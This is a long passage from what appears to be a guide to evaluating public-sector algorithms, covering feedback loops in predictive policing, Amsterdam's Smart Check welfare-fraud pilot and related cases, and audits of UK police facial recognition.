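Reports from the public are incomplete too. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), which describes the method behind a news investigation, cites a government finding that only 41 per cent of victims of violent crime told the police. White victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Crime records can therefore differ between two neighbourhoods with the same amount of violence, even if police treat both the same way.

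### A feedback loop worked by hand

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 11 incidents in district A and 10 in district B. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more records and finds one incident there, as it would have in the other.

| | Records in A | Records in B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 10 |
| After 1 day | 12 | 10 |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 |
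| After 100 days | 111 | 10 |

District A now appears to have 11 times as much crime as District B, which the patrol has never visited. If the starting numbers had been reversed, B would look like the more dangerous district.

The software also gets a perfect score on the most obvious test, its hit rate. It predicted crime in A on 100 days, and an officer found crime there on all 100, so a police chief who looked only at the hit rate would renew the contract.

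Calls from the public weaken the feedback loop. If residents of each district also report one incident a day, the records after 100 days show 211 incidents in A and 110 in the other district. A then seems to have about twice as much crime instead of 11 times as much, but the patrol still goes to A every day.

### What the urn model proves

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a less extreme rule, which chooses the patrol's district at random but gives districts with more records a higher chance. They represent the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the patrol goes to the matching district. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. They generously assume that officers find crime at its true rate.

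When the districts have equal crime, A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but nothing in the process moves it towards one half. The final share follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the starting records of A and B. With records of 11 and 10, the average final share is 52 per cent, but anything from about 31 to 73 per cent would not be unusual. Longer records make the final share more predictable but no fairer. If the records start at 2,000 and 1,000 because police used to patrol A twice as heavily, A will keep getting about two thirds of the patrols.

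Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B 52 per cent of them. They prove that B's share tends to 100 per cent instead.

That proof concerns the very long run. If both districts start with ten records and new records accumulate at their average rates, a rough calculation gives about 10,240 records for A and 20,480 for B by the time B gets two thirds of the patrols. A real force would have replaced its software long before then. The drift matters more when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an urn that gradually lost old records, much as PredPol ignores older data. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the area with more crime,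 although it had only 56.7 per cent of the two areas' total.

Reports from the public limit this effect. If w is the weight of public reports in the records, and a and b are the crime rates of the quieter and busier areas, the quieter area's long-run share of patrols, x, is the smaller solution of

(1 − w)(b − a)x² − [(1 − w)(b − a) + w(a + b)]x + wa = 0

The table applies this formula to the two Oakland areas. It assumes that residents also report crime at its true rate.

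| Weight of public reports | Patrols sent to the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% |

An evaluator should therefore find out early how much of a system's data comes from the public. However, the formula describes the urn model, and in simulations PredPol's own algorithm remained prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

### Correcting for where patrols go

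Ensign and colleagues propose discounting incidents that patrols find in places they visit often. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to district A and 10 to district B, and each patrol finds one incident. If an analyst randomly discards 90 per cent of the incidents from A and 10 per cent of those from B, nine remain for each district, which correctly shows that the two have equal crime. The analyst keeps all reports from the public, because the patrols did not produce them. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data this way, its predictions fluctuated around the true ratio. A police force could do the same without access to the vendor's code.

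The analyst does need to know which incidents patrols found, and she needs some patrols in every district. In the example worked by hand, there were no patrols in B, so she would have nothing to correct. The filter allows for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers search every teenager they meet in A and nobody in B, A will still look worse after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded incidents do not track true crime rates.

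### A simulation in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac, who had run PredPol's published algorithm on the city's 2010 police records of drug crime. To estimate where people really used drugs, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an invented set of residents matching the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, while recorded arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports 200 times as many arrests in these areas as in others.

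The algorithm would have sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm's predictions for those places rose further.

Critics objected that people do not always commit drug crimes where they live. The researchers' organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home, and that the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug use. That is true of the feedback loop's direction, but the loop's strength depends on the assumed 20 per cent.

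The choice of drug crime is a more serious limit. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for police, and no such system was deployed in Oakland. The study therefore shows what could happen if a police force fed the results of its own searches into this kind of software, which is a good reason to forbid the practice, but not how forces actually used the software.

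### A trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied real patrols guided by the kind of algorithm that Lum and Isaac had simulated. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the answer. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol. An algorithm drew the map on some days and a police analyst on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police usually learn about only when victims report them.

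The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The table gives totals for the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| People arrested inside the boxes | Days with the analyst's map | Days with the algorithm's map |
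|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

Chance could explain the change in proportions, but police arrested 100 more Black people and 12 more white people inside the algorithm's boxes. Total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same, so the algorithm may have changed where police made arrests more than how many they made.

Brantingham and colleagues note that the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. The number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. This is reassuring only if the crime records do not depend on the patrols. If the records include crimes that officers discover on patrol, extra patrols can raise both arrests and recorded crimes, leaving the ratio unchanged.

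The trial compared patrols targeted by an algorithm with patrols targeted by analysts. If the analysts already sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods too often, the trial would show no difference when the algorithm did the same. The trial also did not measure stops or searches, and only about 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public end in arrest. It could not isolate a feedback loop either, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, and arrests or reports from one day could later influence either kind of map. The trial observed what officers did, but only for months, whereas a simulation can follow a loop for years but has to rely on assumptions about what officers will find.

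Brantingham and colleagues report that crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm and 3.5 per cent with the analysts, but their data were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm's reduction was larger. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review site, makes the effect seem more certain, reporting that the algorithm reduced crime by a statistically significant 7.4 per cent compared with the analysts' maps.

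### Checking predictions in Plainfield

When police patrol a box where software predicted a crime and none occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, allowed a clearer test because its police bought Geolitica but say they never used it to direct patrols. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) excluded those visits and compared the other 23,631 predictions with crime reports from February to December 2018. It counted a prediction as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during the shift, and it used slightly enlarged boxes to give the software the benefit of the doubt.

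Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below half a per cent. The rate was low partly because police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types. Even if each had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4 per cent. A more informative measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not publish a comparison with randomly placed boxes. An evaluator should compare the software with random boxes and with a simple map of last month's crimes, which costs nothing.

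The result may not apply to Los Angeles, because Plainfield has about 54,000 people and the company warned another department that the software might not be very effective where there is little crime. Because officers ignored the predictions, the test also cannot show how patrols based on them would have affected residents. In an earlier investigation of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup found that the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents.

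### Chicago's list and Delhi's data

An evaluator can test whether being on a predictive policing list protects people. In a 2016 evaluation of an early version of Chicago's list, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, the predictions led to some of the arrests that seem to confirm them. Matching cannot rule out differences between the groups that the records omit, but the result does not support the idea that the list kept people safe.

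Fieldwork can find problems that arise before any software runs. In a 2020 study of Delhi's crime-mapping system, Marda and Narayan observed how police collected its data and found biases that would carry over into its maps. They could learn little about the system's effects, partly because India's right to information law has broad exceptions for law enforcement. An evaluator elsewhere could sit in a police control room, compare what callers say with what staff type, and check whether an address in an informal settlement appears in the right place on the map.

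### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Amnesty International's February 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 UK police forces had deployed predictive tools, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen and 11 to make predictions about people. Amnesty argues that stop-and-search and intelligence records are biased against poor and ethnic minority communities, so predictions based on them lead to more stops and more biased records, and it wants predictive policing banned. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* summarises the report and the police reply.

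The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate resources where most crime is reported, and that targeted patrols deter violence. It also acknowledged that stop and search can be harmful, particularly to Black people, and said that forces must explain or reform any disproportionate use of their powers.

Amnesty and the police chiefs are partly talking about different data. The loop Amnesty describes starts with records of what officers did, while the chiefs defend using data on reported crimes. A force could show which description fits its system by publishing how much of each kind of record it uses. Participants in the British police workshop made a similar distinction when they accepted planned patrols but objected to arrest data.

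A British government white paper in January 2026 announced a national centre, Police.AI, which will receive £115 million over three years to identify, test and scale up AI tools for policing, according to *Police Reform at a Glance* by the defence and security think tank RUSI. Central testing could spare each force the cost of its own study, but a single test cannot cover how patrols and records differ between forces. Campaigners remain opposed, and Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) announced public meetings on crime prediction in London, Manchester and Bristol that autumn.

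The EU's AI Act bans some predictions about individuals but not place-based tools. In the United States, Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking hired its engineers and took over its customers. Newer American systems use other kinds of data. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* relays a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units record only the searches that find something, the method will look better than it is.

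### How to test such a system

Before launch, an evaluator can simulate the system on the force's own records. She should simulate several years and vary the amount of crime that patrols find. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, though the systems responded differently to feedback. In the scenarios where inequality shrank, policing was shifting towards the racial group that had received less of it at the start. A longer run might therefore have reached equality and then produced the opposite bias, so she should plot the whole period instead of comparing only the first and last months.

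Once the system is running, some patrols should ignore its predictions. Suppose that in the two-district example a coin toss decides where the patrol goes on 20 of the 100 days. It visits each district on about ten of those days and finds about ten incidents in each. The full records are still lopsided, at 101 and 20, but the records from the coin-toss days show that crime is equal. Real patrols often find nothing, so a force would need many more such days. Officers would also need the same instructions in both districts. A survey of residents about crimes they did not report would provide another check.

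Officers should log whether each incident came from a public call, a patrol that followed a prediction, another patrol or an existing investigation. They should also log where they went and for how long, including visits where they found nothing. The Markup asked 38 departments for such patrol data, but only Plainfield supplied enough to analyse.

The evaluator should then track stops, searches and complaints by area and ethnicity. Complaints may fall because policing has improved or because residents have given up on the authorities. The Markup cites a study in which more use of force in New York neighbourhoods led to fewer calls to the city's 311 line, which handles problems such as potholes. If people also stop reporting crime, the records for the most heavily policed areas will depend even more on what patrols find.

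The force should set a date on which it will stop using the system unless a review approves continued use. It should also write down in advance which results would count against the system, such as more police stops without fewer victims. The simulation can help to choose the date. If it shows bias emerging after eight months, a three-month pilot is too short to detect it.

The review should also consider whether police are the right people to act on the map. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the data to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Developing or lighting a lot involves no arrests, so it adds nothing to the records that would send more officers to the same place.

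## Running a live pilot and deciding whether to stop: welfare fraud detection

Benefits offices use records of past welfare investigations to build software that chooses whom to investigate next. Tests on old cases show only part of what such software will do, so a careful office runs a pilot, a limited trial on real claims, before deciding whether to adopt it. Amsterdam ran one in 2023 with an algorithm called Smart Check. The city had tested the algorithm for bias, corrected some of the bias it found and consulted welfare recipients, but it still ended the project after the pilot.

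### What a wrong flag costs

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, describes what can happen when an Amsterdam caseworker finds a welfare application suspicious. Investigators can request the applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments may arrive late even if the only problem is a paperwork error. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing. Investigators can also check people who already receive benefits and make them pay money back, which pushes some into debt.

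Dutch law counts every breach of a claimant's duty to provide information as fraud, as the city government notes in a letter to its council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. A claimant who forgets to report a new flatmate can therefore be classed with one who hides a salary, and software trained on the records will flag both.

In the most damaging Dutch case, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Officials had used an algorithm to create risk profiles, but accounts differ on how much it contributed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives it a leading role, while the same newsroom's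 account of Rotterdam's system, *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, calls the extent of its role unclear.

### Rotterdam and the trouble with past investigations

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a scoring model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city, along with training data that officials had disclosed by accident, and ran the model on altered copies of the data.

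In one experiment, the journalists made everyone in one copy of the data a poor speaker of Dutch and everyone in another a good one. The model flagged the poor speakers 2.2 times as often. When the journalists changed only gender, it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Disadvantages also accumulated, and the model was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the profile of a migrant mother as someone with that of a single Dutch man.

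These experiments show what raised a score, but not whether the score was wrong. Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations on privacy grounds, so the journalists could not calculate error rates for each group. The city's evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule. If "50 per cent better" means 1.5 times as many correct selections, about 315 of every 1,000 people the model selected had broken a rule and 685 had not.

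Part of the problem was that the city had trained the model on records of people it had already investigated. It had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in campaigns aimed at one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. About half of the people in these records had broken a rule. If tips uncover more violations than random checks and mostly concern women, the model will associate being a woman with fraud, even if men break the rules just as often.

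The records also contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and being young raised the score. Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam changed the inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because the city could not remove the bias.

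### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with these failures in mind. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 were to go to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the model flags an application: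 one employee checks whether it needs investigation, a second investigates, and a third decides on the benefit.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the technical tests. The city scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined those the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' choices, which few deployers do.

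| Who or what chose the applications | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men (14% more often than women), people without Dutch nationality (30% more often) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as those with a Western one) |
| Corrected model, in testing | Little difference by nationality, but men still did worse and the gap between parents and other applicants had grown |
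| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

The city measured fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Equalising this share spreads wrongful investigations evenly across groups, but as with the risk scores in American courts, satisfying one definition of fairness can violate another. Error rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first model imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If a model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in both groups, it would treat the groups equally by the city's measure. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would wrongly flag 26 per cent of those who were Dutch (14 ÷ 53) and 35 per cent of those who were not (14 ÷ 40).

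### The objections of the Participation Council

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve. It first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to stop.

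The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam gives three reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and some other characteristics as signs of risk. It objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The council wrote that the method was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

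In response, the developers dropped age and reduced the number of inputs, but the project went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the whole council would probably never have supported the idea because its members were so afraid of another scandal. The members' point about proportionality did not depend on fear, even if he was right. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, a city that scores 1,600 people processes the data of about 1,550 honest applicants to look for about 50 fraudulent ones.

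Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

### What happened in the pilot

During the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. According to the joint investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted it. Earlier internal tests had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. The model was also biased again, this time mainly against women and Dutch nationals.

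The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether the pilot had a human comparison. The joint investigation says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. The register entry may explain the contradiction, because it says that an employee checked the model's labels. A review by someone who already knows that the model has flagged an application cannot show what a caseworker would have done without the model.

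In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to refine and test the model. The city council agreed with the alderman the following April. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why a correction can fail in real use

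Amsterdam corrected the first model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the records contain 500 people with Western nationalities, 200 of whom needed investigation, and 500 with non-Western nationalities, 300 of whom did. A common method gives each of the 200 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 300 a weight of 0.83, so both groups count as having 250 people who needed investigation. The other 300 Western people get a weight of 0.83 and the other 200 non-Western people get 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 500. A model trained on these weighted records is less likely to associate inputs typical of non-Western applicants with risk.

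The weights balance two groups in one set of old records. If later applicants have different incomes, housing or nationalities, the same weights can correct too little or too much. They also do nothing for groups left out of the calculation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The growing gap for parents justified the concern about overlooked groups.

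The training data also made the scores too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. If a model learns from data in which half the cases need investigation, its scores can be adjusted to a real population with the formula

r ÷ (1 − r) = s ÷ (1 − s) × p ÷ (1 − p)

where s is the score, p the share of real applicants who need investigation and r the actual chance that this applicant does. With p at 7 per cent, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a chance of only about 9 per cent. For the chance to be 56 per cent, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. The calculation assumes that the scores were accurate for the training data and that caseworkers flagged the right number of people, neither of which is certain. But it fits the conclusion of Lighthouse Reports that the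 threshold was probably too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, though not necessarily the difference between groups.

Small numbers make any such difference hard to interpret. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men. Women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The city would need about 10,700 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At the pilot's pace, 12 more months would have brought the total to no more than about 8,000. A smaller sample would be enough if the model wrongly flagged many more people than in this example.

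Staff may also behave differently once a trial goes live. An expert re-examining an old file knows that nothing will happen to the applicant, while an investigator in a live case can request more documents and find more errors. The city admitted that deciding whether a case was worth investigating was partly subjective. Caseworkers and the corrected model both seemed to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. This may be because the people who judged the flags cleared those two groups more readily. An evaluator could check this by removing names, gender and nationality from a sample of files and asking a second investigator to judge them.

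### How to run a pilot

The first stage should run the model without anyone acting on its scores. Amsterdam did this with its first model, but experts re-examined only the applications the model flagged, so the test could not show whom it missed. An evaluator should also have staff check a random sample of unflagged applications, using documents the office already has so that nobody's payment is delayed. The evaluator should repeat this stage on new applications whenever the developers change the model. A few weeks of scoring applications this way in early 2023 could have shown, before anyone was affected, that the corrected model flagged too many people.

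The next stage is limited use with a comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says that Amsterdam used the model on all incoming applications during the pilot. The city could instead have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, without telling investigators which had flagged each case. With about 800 applications in each half, it could have compared how many people each method sent for investigation and how many of those cases revealed a problem. Payments to flagged applicants should continue during this stage wherever the law allows.

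Before the first live case, the evaluator and the people affected should agree which harms to count and for which groups. Amsterdam had chosen its fairness measure in advance, but a spokesperson confirmed that its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Members of the Participation Council could have suggested including parents as a group. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the office does next, so the evaluator should count days of delayed payment, home visits and requests for documents, as well as wrong flags.

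She should then set conditions for stopping, in numbers wherever possible. The figures below are hypothetical, for a pilot the size of Amsterdam's.

| Result | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The model sends 40 or more of the first 400 applicants for investigation | Pauses the pilot and checks the threshold |
| An honest applicant's payment is more than 14 days late because of a flag | Pays her at once and takes no new cases until it has fixed the cause |
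| By the end date, the model's flags reveal problems no more often than caseworkers' flags | Stops using the model |
| One group is wrongly flagged at least 25% more often than another, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Stops using the model |
| By the end date, there is too little data to judge the difference between groups | Stops, unless elected politicians approve a longer pilot |

The first condition can work within weeks. If caseworkers would normally send 7 per cent of applicants for investigation, they would send about 28 of the first 400, and the number would reach 40 or more by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Amsterdam could therefore have detected an increase in investigations long before it could reliably measure the difference between women and men. If the office checks the other conditions repeatedly during the pilot, it needs stricter limits, because each extra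 check makes it more likely that a chance result will stop the pilot.

The last condition determines what happens to the model if doubt about discrimination remains. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and the alderman stopped the model because he could not be certain of preventing it. No pilot can provide certainty, however many applicants it includes, so an office that demands it has decided against the model in advance. Amsterdam's court of audit had just raised this problem, asking the city's executive to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair and to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to require. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, October 2023), the executive accepted both recommendations and promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval.

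Someone outside the project team needs the authority to stop the pilot. In Amsterdam this was the alderman, who answered to the city council and said that some parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. The team had worked on the model for years and wanted to keep improving it. The Participation Council had asked for a stop 20 months earlier but could only give advice. A city could let such a body pause a pilot until elected politicians vote, which would protect claimants even if the alderman cared less about such objections.

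An office that stops a pilot should also review the cases of people the model flagged, pay any benefits wrongly withheld and publish the results. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still says the model assesses applications better than a staff member and treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

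### A model that stayed and a model that went

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept using a fraud detection model despite finding differences between groups. The model flags possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis from that February, obtained by the legal charity Public Law Project. The department had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had not analysed race or sex. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination and said that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

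An evaluator would need evidence for that defence, starting with how often staff clear wrong flags in each group and how long honest claimants wait. People request an advance because they cannot manage until their first payment, so even a correct decision can harm them if it comes two weeks late.

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024 journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that it disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency later stopped using the model. The journalists' data included both parents chosen at random for investigation and parents chosen by the model, so outsiders could compare the two groups. This comparison is impossible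 if an office investigates only the people its model flags.

### Did the evaluation succeed, or was the aim wrong?

Amsterdam's experience can be read as a success for evaluation. The city looked for harm, found signs of it and stopped after nearly 1,600 applications, whereas Rotterdam used its model to select people for about four years. Amsterdam's project, which cost half a million euros, also produced knowledge that other cities can use. On this reading, the remaining faults are practical, such as the threshold and the missing comparison group, and a better pilot could correct them.

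Critics reply that no pilot could have justified the project. De Zwart told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that past behaviour is a poor basis for predicting what a person will do, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who do not claim the welfare they are entitled to. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that Dutch algorithm policy still does too little to protect people from discriminatory risk models. It calls for a compulsory and binding human rights test and a ban on using a person's origin in risk profiles.

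Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping also had consequences, because applications went back to caseworkers whose selections the city had found to be biased. This is a strong objection to the idea that rejecting the model made the process fair, but a weaker reason to keep Smart Check, which was biased against the same groups in the pilot and, according to the journalists, led to more investigations. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so.

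The pilot could test whether Smart Check selected applicants better than caseworkers did, but not whether the city should profile everyone who asks for help in order to find a few wrongful claims. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have left that question open. The Participation Council had raised it by March 2022, before the city had its first test results. If elected politicians had debated the question then, they could have rejected the plan before any live applicant was scored, or approved it with conditions the pilot had to meet. They could also have compared the plan with other uses of the money. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city hire more people to contact residents personally.

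The biased human process still needs its own evaluation. In its letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom staff select. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

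## Auditing a system in use and the laws that require it

An office that adopts a system after a pilot may use it for years while its staff, its claimants and the software all change. An audit checks a system and its use against stated criteria. Most of the examples below come from police facial recognition in England and Wales, because insiders, regulators and outsiders have all examined it there and one force's failure to check for bias led to an important court judgment.

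### Who audits, and who can ignore the result

| Auditor | Access | What the auditor can find | Who can ignore the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Case files, settings, logs and colleagues | Mistakes in individual cases, early enough to correct them | Managers, who can also keep the findings secret |
| A regulator | Records and staff, within its legal remit | Breaches of the law it enforces, and differences between deployers | The deployer can ignore advice but risks enforcement if it ignores a breach |
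| An outsider without the deployer's help | Published documents, information requests and whatever is visible in public | Missing policies, unpublished tests and the experiences of people affected | Almost anyone, unless a court, a journalist or a politician takes up the findings |

Internal evaluators have the most access to a system but the least power to act on unfavourable findings. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, evaluated its live facial recognition for bias during trials between 2016 and 2019 but did not disclose the results. A deployer can also pay an independent laboratory to evaluate a system, as the same force later did with the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory has access and expertise, but the client chooses the questions. In this case, the questions concerned the software, not what officers did after an alert.

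Outside auditors choose their own questions. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) compares a personal record of the Metropolitan Police's deployments with the force's own account. Anyone can stand near a camera van and watch whom officers stop, but outside auditors know much less about retrospective searches because nobody outside the police can watch them.

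### An audit that outsiders can use

*A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, gives outsiders 41 yes-or-no questions about a police force's use of facial recognition. The questions are based on government guidance, case law and research, and on comments from 35 people in policing, government, universities and campaign groups. The auditor uses only public information and scores each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. A question that public information cannot answer also scores 0.

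Radiya-Dixit scored three trials:

| Part of the audit | Example of a question | South Wales, live cameras, 2017–19 | London, live cameras, 2016–19 | South Wales, officers' phones, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (19 questions) | Are there clear limits on who can be on the watchlist? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (5) | Did police publish the software's accuracy for each group before using it? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
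| Human decisions (8) | Has a published evaluation shown that officers review matches reliably? | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (9) | Can an ethics committee veto the project? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (41) | | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The explanations behind the scores are more useful than the totals. On human review, Radiya-Dixit reports that police confirmed 19 per cent of the software's matches in the London trials as correct. Of the matches that an officer accepted and police then checked with the person, 36 per cent were correct. The officers' review removed many mistakes, but nearly two thirds of the matches they accepted and followed up were wrong. In South Wales the two figures were 24 and 69 per cent. The software's figures may be a little too low, because matches that nobody followed up count as incorrect. Live systems now make far fewer errors, but these trials are rare evidence of how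 well officers catch mistakes.

The phone trial shows why an auditor needs all four parts. The software ranked the right person first every time an officer used it, which earned it full marks for performance. But the watchlist contained every custody photograph the force held, including those of people who had not been convicted. Oversight was also weak. The ethics committee included police officers, and members of the force had made up 63 per cent of attendees at its meetings during the earlier live trials.

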